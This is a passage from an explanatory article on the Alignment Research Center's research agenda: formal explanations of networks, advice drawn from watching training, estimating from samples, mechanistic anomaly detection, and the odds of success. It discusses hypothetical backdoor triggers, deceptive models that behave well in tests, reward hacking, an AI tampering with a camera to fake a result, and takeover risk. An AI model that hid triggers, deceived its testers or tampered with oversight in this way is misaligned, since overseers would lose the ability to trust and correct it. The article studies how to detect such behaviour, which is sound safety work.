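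ARC doesn't rely on waiting until training finishes and then analysing the weights, for a reason that comes from cryptography. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble a program so that an efficient observer can learn nothing about the original except its input-output behaviour. (The formal guarantee is slightly weaker. If two equally long programs behave identically, an efficient observer can't tell which one a scrambled version came from.) If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case.

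A simpler kind of secret shows what watching the training could add. Suppose a model misbehaves when a request contains a factor of a certain 600-digit number, the product of two large primes. Someone who reads the finished weights can find the number and see that the model checks for its factors, but probably can't factor it, and so can't tell which requests are dangerous. If they had also seen the training process multiply the two primes, they could write the primes into the advice.

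This argument is about the worst case. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, and researchers have recovered real mechanisms from the finished weights of small networks. So finished weights may be enough to explain many models. But ARC wants a method that still works if training has produced something hidden, and nobody has shown that finished weights are enough in that case.

Watching the training also has a practical drawback. Developers often build new models by training old ones further. Matolcsi thinks that if ARC finished its tools and then learned that a company was still using a base model from 2024, ARC might have to ask the company to train a new one from scratch.

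ARC also doesn't know what form the advice should take. Winer's best guess is some kind of compression, and his example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce the whole network, but it would take as long to run as the original training. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked, because ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He says good toy examples would be a big win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

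### What needs explaining

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical of its plan, and in 2025 he described the obstacles he saw. The one he feared most concerns facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text did, and an explanation of the network has to accept this as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever somebody asks it to, the explanation is useless for safety, because a deceptive model would do the same in tests.

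ARC planned at the time to give an algorithm a limited computing budget to spend on whatever was most important and easiest to explain, rather than draw a line between what needed explaining and what didn't. Matolcsi objected that nobody knew how to make the algorithm choose well. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. An algorithm that gets credit for deeper explanations might spend its budget on rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the model never used, and run out before it reached anything related to deception. To avoid this, the algorithm would have to explain only what the model itself "knows", and Matolcsi wasn't sure that this idea makes sense.

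He saw a similar problem with anything outside the network. If a model uses a search engine, an explanation of its success has to include facts about the internet. Explanations that refer to goals are also risky. People reasonably expect to find food in a shop because the staff want to stock the shelves and are good at it. But "the AI is good at making the camera show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the camera.

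Christiano replied in a 2026 comment, after returning to ARC, that the plan had become more concrete and no longer needed to divide effort in this way. ARC now wants to build a single explanation of everything the network has learned. It would build this explanation during training, without any particular question in mind, and the result would be about as large as the network. The explanation would leave out the many details of the network's behaviour that follow no pattern. When somebody asks a question, the estimator would work out as many of these details as it can with the available computing power.

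ARC also no longer accepts brute facts about pure computation. It once expected to treat the value of a queen in chess as one. Now it wants to use the rules and the players' networks to calculate how much losing the queen lowers the chance of winning, more accurately than playing out games would. Brute facts would come only from data about the world, and ARC would prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." A claim like "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model, so it should have to follow from simpler facts.

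This answers the question of how to divide the effort, but it makes the agenda depend more on the second bet. If an algorithm can explain everything a network has learned using about as much compute as training did, nobody has to choose what to explain first. Otherwise, Matolcsi's problem returns. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. However, these steps are easier to test. The 432-weight network has learned only an exactly defined task, with no brute facts about the world, so a failure to explain it would be hard to excuse.

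### Data from the world

No formula describes the requests people send to a model, so ARC lets an estimator learn about them from samples. In Winer's simplest case, the input x follows a normal distribution with a known variance but an unknown mean. The estimator uses the samples to estimate the mean, then calculates the network's average output from that estimate instead of running the network on every sample.

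The gain is largest for rare events. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and we want the probability that x is greater than 3, which is 0.135%. If we estimate it by counting how often this happens in T samples, the expected squared error is about 0.00135/T. If we estimate the mean and calculate the probability from it, the expected squared error is about 0.00002/T, nearly 70 times smaller.

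But the calculation depends on the assumed distribution being accurate. If 1% of inputs came from a wider distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the true probability would more than double, but the mean would still be 0 and the estimate would hardly change. Real requests are far more varied than this, and the unusual ones may matter most. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on such problems, though he now sees them as a series of well-defined technical questions. Christiano also accepts that ARC still has to decide which facts about the world to learn. He proposes learning whatever helps to predict the model's performance, since the model learned its own facts in the same way.

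### Good results for the wrong reasons

An accurate estimate of how often a model's outputs look good would not show whether they look good for the right reasons. ARC uses the name "mechanistic anomaly detection" for a tool that would show this. Given an explanation of why a model normally does well, the tool would flag any input on which the model did well through a different mechanism. In the diamond example, it should raise an alarm if the camera shows a diamond because of tampering. Winer says this would cure both deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

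He also says that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Work on it has mostly stopped while ARC first tries to understand why models do well. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a different mechanism. A camera that switches to night mode also produces its picture in an unusual way, and people would soon ignore an alarm that went off every evening.

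ARC might not need an explanation that people can read in some cases. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a commenter asked how an explanation that nobody can read could show that a chess program had stopped trying to win. ARC replied that the word "trying" would never appear, but the estimated chance of winning would fall. For an attempted takeover, people could ask how likely an investigation of the incident is to find something horribly wrong, which replaces a question about motives with one about an observable result. This approach fails if the model could also fool the investigation, and ARC concedes that its ideas for dealing with that are far from complete.

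A more basic problem is that an efficient test for separating good actions from tampering may not always exist, even given perfectly labelled examples of both. If it doesn't, then in a sense the model does not represent the fact that it is tampering, and no explanation of the model could reveal it. ARC raised this question in 2022, but had neither a strong argument that such tests always exist nor a convincing counterexample.

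### The odds

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to make this work with real-world data, and to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. Matolcsi gave the ambitious plan roughly a 0% chance, though he admitted this might sound overconfident. He recalled that his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

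These figures are personal judgements, and 10% is low enough that neither success nor failure would do much to show who was right. They are more useful for deciding how to use the research. A 10% chance is too low to plan on having these explanations, and Christiano describes ARC's approach as a backup in case more ordinary methods fail. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that they will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a fair chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, because its technical claims are now specific enough to test.

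### Whether informal accounts face the same obstacles

Christiano argued in 2022 that if ARC fails, researchers who go back to human-readable explanations will probably face the same obstacles. ARC needs some explanation of a behaviour, while most interpretability researchers want one that is also short or understandable, which is a stricter requirement. If a model has a neuron that represents whether a person is in front of the camera, the hard part for both is finding that neuron. If the representation is a complicated function of many neurons, both have to work out the function.

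This is convincing for some of the obstacles. If a regularity has no explanation, it has none in words. A human reader, or an AI agent reading on someone's behalf, would be as unable to make sense of scrambled weights as the algorithms of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC also points out that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo. Anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should therefore be able to understand AlgZoo's tiny networks first.

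Other obstacles come from the demand for a complete account that yields a number. An interpretability researcher can choose one behaviour, accept "Obama follows Barack" without further explanation, and stop when the account is good enough to use. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic that moved away from full reverse-engineering now work more this way. By that standard, the explanation of what the five neurons do in the 432-weight network is already a success. Christiano said that ARC's goal could be the harder one, since an explanation that convinces people might not be valid as a formal argument.

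The formal approach has an advantage over informal work because, once it defines a good explanation, a computer can search for one and measure its progress, as gradient descent does in training. But the search can't start until ARC has a suitable language for explanations, and it doesn't have one yet for networks with trained weights.
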